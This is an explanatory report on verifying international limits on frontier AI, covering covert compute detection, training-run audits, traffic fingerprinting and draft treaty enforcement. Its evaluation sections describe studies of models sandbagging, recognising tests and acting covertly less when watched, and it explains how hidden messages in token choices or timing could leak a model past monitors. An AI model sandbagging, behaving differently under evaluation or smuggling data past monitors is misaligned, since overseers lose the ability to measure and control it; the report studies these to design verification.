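Limits on training don't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so some proposals would also restrict certain kinds of AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions. Eight target covert projects, 12 target organisations that have declared themselves and five target the use of declared chips. The other three would keep research-capable AI systems and know-how from emerging or spreading.

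Research is harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the models' new algorithms with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s use about as much power as three or four electric kettles, and he knows of no method that would find every such cluster. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers must eventually run larger tests, which are easier to find.

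Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could realistically interview many of them. Governments could also pay for information. The US securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For whistleblowers in a secret state project, asylum for their families might matter more than money.

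Whistleblowers are less reliable than a simple calculation suggests. If each of 200 people on a project independently had a 1% chance per year of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance each year that at least one of them did. By the same calculation, the Soviet germ weapons programme should have come to light almost immediately. The calculation fails because people in a secret state programme don't decide independently whether to talk, since they all face the same guards and the same punishment.

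Whistleblowers would also become less useful if AI systems took over most AI research, because a covert project would need few people. Scher expects this to happen within several years. A violator would then need only compute, which is one reason he calls secret data centres the hardest problem for verification.

Inspectors might still detect some covert projects at declared sites. A team with a few hidden chips could develop a new algorithm but would need far more compute to train a large model with it. If the team did that training at a declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the code could notice an unpublished method. They could also test new models for improvements that the declared chips and known methods don't explain. Neither check would detect a project with a large secret site.

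Scher acknowledges that he ranked the 28 mechanisms by informal judgement, not by experiment. He also estimates that a criminal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but says this figure is speculative.

### Searches that nobody resisted

No published study has tested these methods against a state that was hiding an AI site. Epoch usually starts with news reports, company documents and permits before checking satellite images, so its results show how well analysts can confirm sites already mentioned in public sources. The underwater study and the analysis of the 28 mechanisms are desk studies based on published sources. Intelligence agencies may do much better than researchers who rely on public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, but a state intent on cheating would also try much harder to hide its sites than Google does in Omaha.

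Governments could run a better test without a treaty. One country could set up a few small AI sites and disguise some of them, and an ally's analysts could search the region without knowing how many there were. The share of sites they found at each size would be a first measurement of the detection probability, and the number of ordinary buildings they flagged would give a false-alarm rate. Even a poor result would be useful, because negotiators could set the treaty's limit at a size that inspectors can find.

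### How long would a covert project stay hidden?

None of these studies estimates how long a secret AI project would go undetected. The AI Futures Project's work on Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, comes closest. It gives figures for how much compute China could hide and how long China would need to succeed.

A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the group, quotes its central estimate. If China began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal, it would have an 80% chance of acquiring between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median, before allowing for detection, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At about 1 kW per chip, that would fill 150 sites of 10 MW each.

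American officials might suspect a diversion of that size long before they had unambiguous evidence of it, so the time to detection would depend on how much proof they wanted before responding.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger in the group that wrote the plan, puts the share of chips that could stay hidden at 1.5%. It reports the group's calculation that a project with so little compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The group argues that a covert project can copy other people's algorithms but not their chips. Plan A therefore holds back new algorithms and lets declared compute grow, which leaves the covert project with little to copy.

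That decade is a response window, not the time it takes to detect a violation. With the payoffs in Gan's example and a ten-year window, monitoring would deter cheating even if it took 26 years on average to find a violation, though it would not catch most cheaters. With a one-year window, the equivalent average is 31 months.

The AI Futures Project admits "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects, and its members had different intuitions about them. The group considers them much more worrying if a deal begins after AI systems have largely automated coding. If a late start cut the window from ten years to two, monitoring would have to find a violation within about five years on average, roughly as long as the secret CFC-11 production lasted before scientists reported it.

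## Technical studies: checking declared compute and the models run on it

A state could break an AI agreement using only data centres it has declared. It could declare 10,000 chips, say they are training a permitted model, and use some of their time to train an undeclared one. It could also train the model it declared and then make that model look weaker than it is.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how inspectors might catch this. The working paper, written for RAND, an American research institute, draws on 18 expert interviews and published work. At a declared site, inspectors need to know whether the chips did the declared work, whether they did anything else, and whether the declared work was allowed. They have to find this out without seeing the owner's models, data or code, because of the transparency-security trade-off described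 earlier.

### Recording a training run

Suppose a developer declares that 10,000 chips will train a model for 100 days. To check this, inspectors first need a record of chip activity that doesn't depend on the developer's word.

One source of evidence is the traffic between machines, which devices called network taps can copy as it passes. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary designs, so manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. At about 100 gigabytes a second, even one of these would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer has to supply the keys, though only to the chips that do the checking.

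The developer then commits to the record by giving inspectors a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the data. The developer keeps the sensitive data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, so the developer can't rewrite the record after learning which part inspectors want to examine.

A developer could hash the record of an invented training run, so inspectors have to rerun some of the recorded training to check that the record is true.

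### Re-running a sample

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. Inspectors can choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them. If the declared code and data are genuine, the repeated training should produce roughly the same second checkpoint.

Baker and colleagues would do this in a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, so it can rely on the result. The inspected side controls everything that leaves the building and can limit the output to little more than a pass or a fail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider such a jointly trusted site very hard to achieve.

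If the developer saves a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the 100-day run has 9,600 segments. The chance of catching at least one false segment depends on how many are false and how many inspectors re-run:

| Share of segments re-run | 10 are false (0.1%) | 96 are false (1%) | 960 are false (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 segments) | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 0.4% (38 segments) | 4% | 32% | 98% |
| 1% (96 segments) | 10% | 62% | over 99% |
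| 3% (288 segments) | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
| 10% (960 segments) | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

Given the 32% threshold in Gan's example, re-running 0.4% of the work would therefore be enough to deter a developer from falsifying 1% of it, provided that detection always led to a response. If 1% of the segments are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the run's record has ten thousand segments or ten million.

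The table assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If it did so only half the time, inspectors would need about twice as many checks. Some kinds of cheating would also leave very few false segments. A developer could join pieces of two genuine training runs and present them as one, so that only the segment at the join was wrong. Re-running 1% of the segments would have a 1% chance of including it. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest testing every segment in a way that needs little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters.

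A developer might also write "training" code that copies in a finished model piece by piece, or choose the data so carefully that a fake run reproduces correctly. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring a random starting point and a random data order, and by checking that each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts.

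Re-running a declared computation doesn't always reproduce the original result, even when the declaration was honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Inspectors have to tolerate some differences to avoid false alarms, but tolerating large ones makes cheating easier to hide. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of such differences when a finished model answers questions. They think developers could remove all six fairly simply, but are less confident about training.

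### Accounting for the chips' time

Even if every declared segment is genuine, the chips may also have done undeclared work. Compute accounting is meant to rule this out by comparing how long the chips ran with how long the declared work should have taken.

The 10,000 chips provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, with 40% of capacity in use, the declared run of about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations would take all of them. But if the developer's engineers have secretly raised the share of capacity in use to 50%, the declared run takes only 19.2 million chip-hours. The remaining 4.8 million are enough for a secret run of about 8.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is more than eight times a limit of 10²⁴ but less than 1% of a limit of 10²⁷.

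Inspectors could assume 50% from the start, but then an honest developer that reached only 40% would appear to be missing 4.8 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer become more efficient. They accept that methods like this suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared use. Tolerating it becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

Sensors could narrow the margin by measuring the chips' power use. But the number of calculations a chip performs per unit of energy varies with its temperature, clock speed and the type of work. Inspectors could instead look for the pattern each kind of work produces in the power supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power, network and chip data from a computing cluster.

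That accuracy is less impressive when training is rare. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were training runs and the software misclassified 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that power use alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

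A cheater would try to disguise training as other work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this case with recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, including periods when training was hidden inside declared work for users. These recordings are a useful start, but they cover only one kind of chip. A data centre has thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues think precise accounting might need a sensor on each one.

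### A traffic recorder that neither side has to trust

The two sides also have to trust the taps. The data centre's owner may suspect espionage if inspectors supply them, and inspectors may suspect that the taps skip some of the traffic if the owner does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

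The device would sit where data enters and leaves the data centre and hash everything that passes. Simple optical splitters would copy the light in the fibres, so each side could watch what the other's processors sent without being able to interfere. The owner could confirm that inspectors received only hashes, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered the hashes on the way.

The owner might still hide messages in unused parts of the data packets or in the packets' timing, so the device would overwrite the unused parts with random numbers and release the packets on a fixed schedule. Each side would contribute to every random number, so neither could choose it. Each hash would also have to cover a reasonably long stretch of text. If it covered a single word, inspectors could hash every word in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched.

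So far the device is only a design, and nobody has tested whether it would catch cheating. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components at high speeds, and they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

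Their calculations suggest that storage wouldn't be an obstacle. For a data centre with 100,000 chips answering users' questions, the disks to store a year of outgoing text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

The largest leak they find is in the AI's own answers. Inspectors who re-run a question have to accept small differences in the answer, so the owner could choose among acceptable answers to spell out a hidden message. Each token (a word or part of one) can carry only about 0.1 bits of the message, but 200,000 chips at full capacity would produce enough tokens to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that always gives exactly the same answer to the same question would fix this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released such software in 2026 and reported little loss of speed.

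The owner could leak much less data by faking hardware failures, about 1,200 bits a day, by choosing when a connection breaks off. That is far too little to send out a model, but it adds up to about 4,700 characters of plain text a month, perhaps enough to describe a new training method. The device would therefore be better at keeping a secretly trained model inside the building than at containing what the researchers learned from it.

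It also records only what crosses the data centre's boundary. In the 100-day example, inspectors would have a record of the data going in and the model coming out, but not of the traffic between chips during training. Secret training could continue as long as its results stayed inside. The scheme depends on guards and inspections to make sure data can't leave any other way.

### The confidential-computing pilot

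Testing a finished model raises a similar secrecy problem. The developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the testers may not want to reveal their questions. A test of knowledge about biological weapons can contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, is meant to solve this. Each side supplies encrypted data, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved and signs the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic tried it together and showed that organisations could jointly inspect a program, then run it on private data from more than one of them without revealing their data to each other.

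This gave the participants good reason to believe that the agreed program had run and that their secrets were safe, provided that the chip worked as its maker claimed. That assumption is reasonable among cooperating organisations but much less safe between rival states, one of which may have designed the chip or be able to break into it. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD, two leading chip makers. Harack thinks the pilot's approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but he wouldn't rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

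A hardware flaw in the chips could be extremely expensive to fix, because engineers usually can't repair it after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is one reason they also consider separate devices that owners could add to their existing chips.

A confidential test also doesn't show that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart would compare the model and code in the test with those used in training or to serve the public. The hashes from the training record could help, since the tested model should have the same hash as the last checkpoint of the declared run. Inspectors would also have to examine the surrounding code, because a developer could write it to switch to a safer model whenever a question looked like a test.

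### When the right model gets a low score

Even when inspectors are sure they have the right model, it may do badly on a test of dangerous skills for reasons other than lacking those skills.

The simplest way to hide a model's capabilities is to test it poorly. A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one attempt, but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once if it gets 50. A developer that wanted a low score could allow few attempts, withhold useful tools or write unhelpful instructions, and all of this might look like carelessness.

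A developer can also train a model to underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, the model might answer certain questions correctly only when it sees a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well experts could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those.

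The second team couldn't do so reliably. Questioning the models failed when a sandbagging model imitated a weaker one well. Examining the models' internal workings was more promising but still not dependable. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct example of the task did restore their full performance. But the same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that anyone had hidden anything.

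This result is still useful for a treaty that limits what models can do, because inspectors mainly need to know how capable a model is, and extra training can show that even if it leaves the developer's intentions unclear. But inspectors would need permission to train the model as well as question it, so the work would probably have to happen in the jointly trusted data centre. The experiment also used only five models, and a government with time and money might find a way to make a model resist such training.

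A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, even if its developer didn't intend this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well do better.

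A model that recognises a test can affect the result even if it doesn't cheat. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, so the real improvement may have been smaller than measured.

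Inspectors can use the compute record to partly check all of these explanations. Models trained with more compute usually perform better, so if the record shows a very large training run and the model scores like one trained with much less compute, inspectors should look more closely. They couldn't treat the low score as a violation, because large training runs sometimes go badly.

### What inspectors could check now

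Some checks need no new technology. Inspectors with access to a declared data centre can count its chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes them. They can also interview staff. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make regular visits of equal length to an office run by the inspectors, so their employer can't tell who reported something. Each employee could privately read the part of the declaration that covers their work and say whether it is accurate. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, so many people might be able to spot a false declaration, although a government could keep a secret project small.

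A blunter rule may also be easier to check. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions but can't efficiently contribute to a large training run. They think engineers could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Inspectors would learn that particular chips weren't taking part in large-scale training, but not what those chips were doing.

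Checking the 100-day training run in detail is still years away. Nobody can yet prove from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code, and the jointly trusted data centres and sufficiently secure chips don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until much more research and adversarial testing has been done. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that one version of the hardware-enabled guarantees that Aarne and Petrie study could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. If governments wanted an agreement sooner, inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology by examining data centres and code directly, but they would learn more of the other side's secrets.

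Several of these methods will produce findings that prove nothing by themselves, such as an odd power pattern, a shortfall in chip-hours or an unexpectedly low test score. Baker and colleagues would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or project more intensively, and only then ask for more intrusive access or a temporary chip shutdown. More checking can settle some doubts quickly. In the earlier example, re-running 3% of a suspicious training run instead of 0.4% would raise the chance of finding a 1% falsification from 32% to 95%. A low test score is harder to resolve, because if extra training improves the model, inspectors still won't know whether its developer hid the ability or never found it.

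## Draft AI treaties: what happens after a violation is found

A shortfall in chip-hours or a strange power reading gives a government reason to suspect its rival, but somebody still has to decide what the evidence means and what to do about it. Several groups have drafted AI agreements that cover this step. No government has adopted any of them, so they show only what the drafters think would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote one of the plans discussed below, told Lawfare, a national security law website, that many ambitious AI plans prove unworkable once somebody thinks through how to carry them out.

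The same hypothetical case can test all the drafts. Suppose a government declares two million AI chips and inspectors count 3,000 fewer. The missing chips are H100s, worth about $94 million at 2025 prices. The gap could be a clerical error, or the chips could be running in a secret data centre that draws about 3 MW, which satellites would probably miss. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the missing chips could finish a training run of 10²⁴ calculations in just under ten days.

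### Five days to explain

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and don't expect developers to learn how to control superintelligence before building it. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared site, and each government must update its register of these chips at least every 90 days.

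Under the draft, a government couldn't explain 3,000 missing chips by claiming that they had broken down or were in transit, unless it had already told the coalition. A broken chip counts as a working one until the coalition's technical staff certify its destruction, and a government has to give 14 days' notice before it moves any chips. But if the chips disappeared just after the register was updated, it might not show the loss for 90 days, which is long enough for nine training runs at the limit.

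Article XI of the draft then sets out what happens:

1. The government that is concerned notifies the accused government, the coalition's director-general and its Executive Council.
2. The accused government acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and provides an explanation within five days.
3. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the first government can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection. The council can also ask its technical staff for more evidence.
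4. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the violator's AI work, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues cut this to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. Once the council approves an inspection, the host government has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other governments can watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.

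The procedure is meant to produce rulings fast enough that governments will wait for them. A government that suspects a secret project can wait for the council or act alone. If the project is real, it advances each day the government waits, so a slow procedure makes a worried government more likely to act alone, perhaps because of a misunderstanding. If the council approved an inspection on the day the explanation arrived, inspectors could enter a suspected site six days after the first notice. In six days, 3,000 hidden chips could do about 62% of a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, and in a month they could finish three such runs.

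The accused government must explain itself within five days and has a deadline for opening the suspected site, but the council has no deadline for its ruling. An inspection also requires a known site, so if nobody knows where the chips went, the accusing government may get only the explanation.

### Who can block a ruling

At first, only the United States and China sit on the Executive Council, and both must agree before it can approve an inspection or take any other active step. The draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. If the missing chips were Chinese, China could apparently block both the inspection and a finding against itself, and the United States could do the same in its own case. The procedure might therefore work well against a smaller country, if the two powers agreed, but fail in a dispute between them.

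Scher and colleagues chose a small council because the United States and China dominate AI and because fewer members can change the rules more quickly. They also expect the two countries to judge compliance for themselves. The coalition's technical staff would pass everything they learned to both governments, so each could see the evidence even if the council deadlocked.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar draft with the same deadlines but a different council. The council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a majority can approve an inspection or find a violation. No member has a veto, so the others could outvote the accused. The lack of a veto would make enforcement more likely if the treaty existed, but it could also make the treaty harder to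 agree on, because the United States and China would have to let other governments order inspections of their most sensitive sites.

Both drafts give the accused country some control over an inspection by requiring its approval of the inspectors, though they provide for lists of acceptable people to be drawn up in advance. Each country also faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so a cheater could wait until they ran out, as in von Stengel's model of a fixed quota.

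### Acting without a ruling

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets a single government take protective actions if it has credible evidence that somebody is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the government should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

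Similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. The draft spells them out because its drafters think the agreement depends on deterrence, and because written conditions may help prevent abuse.

But the council's review has the same weakness as its rulings, because a member that attacked without good reason could block a finding against itself. An accused member can therefore stop the collective response but not the unilateral one, which gives a worried government a reason to skip the procedure it is supposed to wait for.

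Every party also promises not to retaliate against a measured protective action or treat it as a provocation. A nuclear-armed country seems unlikely to keep this promise while another country is bombing its data centres.

Three thousand missing chips might not be enough to permit protective action. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a training run 10% over the limit is treated the same as one a thousand times over it. The draft makes no such presumption about missing chips, so the accusing government would need other evidence of what they were for.

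The draft treaty does give governments a quieter way to respond. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. A government that didn't believe its rival's explanation could withhold approval for the rival's next run. The draft doesn't call this a penalty, but it would work as one, and the accused couldn't block it. A government could also abuse this power to slow down a rival that had done nothing wrong.

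The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website includes another response that doesn't require proof of guilt. If inspectors can't establish what declared chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off. This would settle many doubts about declared chips, but it wouldn't help with chips that nobody can find.

Both texts also try to stop countries from escaping their commitments by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the NPT in 2003. A country must give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, hand over or disable its larger groups of chips. After leaving, it would still face protective actions if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be difficult in practice, since sanctions didn't stop North Korea.

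### Plan A tolerates some hidden chips

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario rather than a treaty text. *AI 2040*, which introduces the plan, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan's model, discussed earlier, tests whether a pause like the one in the plan could hold.

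According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments would allow chip makers to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. They would then move all but the 1.5% or so of chips that might stay hidden to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could check the other's activity.

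Each country would apparently keep most of its AI hardware in large data centres that the other could easily bomb. If one country openly broke the deal and began racing, the other could destroy much of the hardware the violator needed.

Astral Codex Ten gives more detail on how the two governments would learn about cheating than on how they would respond. Each would apparently judge the evidence for itself. Other countries would join as observers with little real say, so they couldn't settle a dispute between the two. A government would probably respond to serious cheating by ending the deal and resuming the AI race, with an implicit threat of attack.

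The plan assumes some cheating will happen. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of that total goes to AI research and development, so declared research has around 200 times the covert project's compute.

This makes 3,000 missing chips much less alarming than they would be under the MIRI draft, because a government that already plans for 500,000 hidden chips learns little from a gap of 0.6% of that number. How they went missing would still matter a great deal, because if someone had taken them from a whitesite without the auditors noticing, the same method might work for 300,000.

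Smuggling makes the tracing harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Many of the chips' owners may not want to declare them to anyone, including the Chinese government. If chips are missing from China's declaration, a private firm could therefore have hidden them without the government's knowledge.

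### Objections to Plan A

Better monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what it finds. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the plan's greatest weakness is conduct rather than technology, because people in charge can see evidence of a problem and still explain it away. The essay proposes a standard of behaviour for decision-makers as a remedy.

The plan expects AI forecasting tools to help politicians and voters judge the consequences of their choices. Such a tool could estimate the chance that the missing chips were a clerical error. But a government might not trust a forecast from its rival's AI, and even if it did, it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

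Some of the equipment also doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for whitesites to take one to two years to prepare. A follow-up post, *Plan A*, calls for more work on converting data centres so that they can run finished models but not train new ones, and for faster progress on lie detectors and on AI systems that can audit a site without revealing its secrets. The deal in the scenario begins in 2029, which leaves time for some of this work, but only if somebody funds it beforehand.

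The MIRI draft depends less on new technology, because inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The chip counts and cameras described earlier would be enough to discover that 3,000 chips were missing, but not to find them.

In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected to Plan A's openness about research, arguing that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI would need only modest hardware. The reader wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas, and wanted Chinese officials working permanently in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

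Other readers replied that the plan does try to slow the development of new algorithms. One estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which a small project wouldn't have. One of the plan's authors was open to stricter limits if governments had the will to impose them, but thought restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

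Someone also pointed out that keeping research secret from the public wouldn't keep it from the two governments. If their officials sat in each other's laboratories, both would learn about an efficient algorithm, and each could use it in secret. The first reader replied that the restrictions would at least delay the algorithm's discovery.

That objection seems hard to answer under either approach. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, six years from now 3,000 chips could do what takes about 2.2 million today. A shortfall that both sides could safely ignore when the deal began might by then be enough chips for a dangerous secret project.

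Plan A also lets the amount of declared compute grow. Some critics would prefer to dismantle most of it, because a covert project that built a better AI could use that AI to plan the seizure of declared data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their own draft agreement preserves the chips because they think monitoring can work and want people to continue using existing AI.

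### Chips that report and chips that obey

An agreement could also rely on the hardware-enabled guarantees that Aarne and Petrie study. The chips could either report what they have computed and leave the response to governments, or block forbidden computations under rules that the parties update with agreed digital signatures.

If chips only send reports, 3,000 missing ones would just stop sending them. A chip that stops reporting could be broken, disconnected or in secret use, so the other government would still have to investigate. The technology would provide much better evidence about the chips that report, but governments would have to decide what to do about the others.

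Rules could be enforced through the chips themselves, without anyone deciding who was guilty. If each chip needed a new licence every 30 days to keep working, missing chips that couldn't get one would stop within a month. An owner that had merely lost track of its chips could reconnect them and continue using them. Only the missing chips would be disabled, and a false alarm would do little damage.

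In that month, though, the chips could complete three training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. Licences also wouldn't stop older chips without the locks, or chips whose owner had broken the locks, the danger Aarne and Petrie warn about.

Scher and colleagues mention licences that need approval from several governments, but leave them out of the draft. They also mention "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's large groups of chips. A killswitch would be a very strong threat, but dangerous in a crisis. A government that expected its rival to use the switch would have a reason to use its own first, and nobody could reverse the damage if the suspicion was wrong. A licence that a government can renew after a mistake is much safer.

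Neither option is ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study, expect it to take two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat in secret. They think fitting controls to existing chips might take one to two years if governments were already tracking those chips.

### The same gap under each draft

| Agreement | Who decides | How quickly | Is the response automatic? | What 3,000 missing chips would trigger |
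|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, US-China council | Both powers together, or one acting alone | Five days to explain; no deadline for a ruling | No | A request for an explanation, then possible deadlock |
| Book website draft, 15-member council | A majority | The same | Only where inspectors can't check declared chips, which the owner must switch off | A request for an explanation, then a vote |
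| Plan A | Apparently each government for itself | As fast as each government decides | Apparently not | Probably questions, since the plan already allows for hidden chips |
| Chips that only report | Each government for itself | Silence could show within days | No | An investigation |
| Chips that enforce rules | The parties when they write the rules | Up to 30 days in the example | Yes, for chips with working locks | The missing chips stop working |

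The drafts differ most in how much hidden computing power they can tolerate. If a treaty's central rule is a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, a few thousand hidden chips can break it in ten days. Plan A assumes that both sides could tolerate far more than that for years, because its declared projects would stay well ahead. The parties to a treaty with a strict limit therefore need to respond quickly even to small gaps, whereas a looser limit leaves them time to ask questions first.

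### Graduated responses

Most small gaps would probably be ambiguous. Suppose there is a 5% chance, before the count, that the government is hiding chips. A small gap appears in 60% of counts if it is hiding them and in 20% if it is honest but keeps poor records. Finding the gap raises the probability of cheating to about 14%. Suppose also that honest governments explain such gaps within five days 80% of the time, while cheats invent a convincing story 20% of the time. If no convincing explanation arrives in five days, the probability rises to 39%.

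That is too high to ignore, but too low to justify an attack or the end of the treaty. The MIRI draft has a range of penalties between those extremes but doesn't say which breach deserves which penalty. A treaty could settle this in advance. The timings and amounts here are only illustrative:

| Day | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The count is 3,000 chips short | Inspectors secure chip records and camera footage, then ask for an explanation in private |
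| 5 | No convincing explanation | The government switches off 3,000 declared chips while inspectors recount |
| 15 | The recount confirms the gap | The rival withholds approval for new training runs, and inspectors visit more sites |
| 30 | Inspectors find that the government hid the chips | The government gives up the hidden chips and 15,000 declared ones |
| Any | Inspectors find a large secret training run | The rival resumes its own AI development |

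The early steps are easy to reverse. If the chips turn up on day 12, the government will have lost a week's use of 0.15% of its declared compute. Giving up chips permanently is a much heavier penalty, so it should require stronger evidence.

The forfeit has to exceed the value of the hidden chips, because a cheater expects to keep them some of the time. Suppose a hidden chip is worth three declared ones, since it can do forbidden work, and inspectors have a 25% chance of finding it. Hiding 3,000 chips is then worth 75% of 9,000, or 6,750 declared chips on average, compared with 3,000 for declaring them. A forfeit of 15,000 declared chips cancels this advantage and is still less than 1% of the two million the government declared. With a 10% chance of discovery, the forfeit would have to be 51,000. If the chance were above two-thirds, losing the hidden chips would be enough to remove the advantage.

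The procedure should also start without an accusation. European governments waited six years to use the snapback against Iran, partly because starting it was a serious political decision. If an inspector's count triggered the procedure, no government would have to make that decision.

A treaty could also borrow the snapback's reversed vote, so that each response would take effect unless the council agreed to stop it. In a council where the United States and China both have to agree, the accused could then not block a response without the accuser's consent. But the accuser could more easily insist on an unjustified penalty, so the reversed vote would suit the reversible steps better than the severe ones.

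A government could still refuse to switch off or surrender its chips. Chips that need a renewable licence to run would help, because the other parties could let the licence expire. Without such chips, the treaty would have to treat refusal itself as evidence and move the dispute to the next step.

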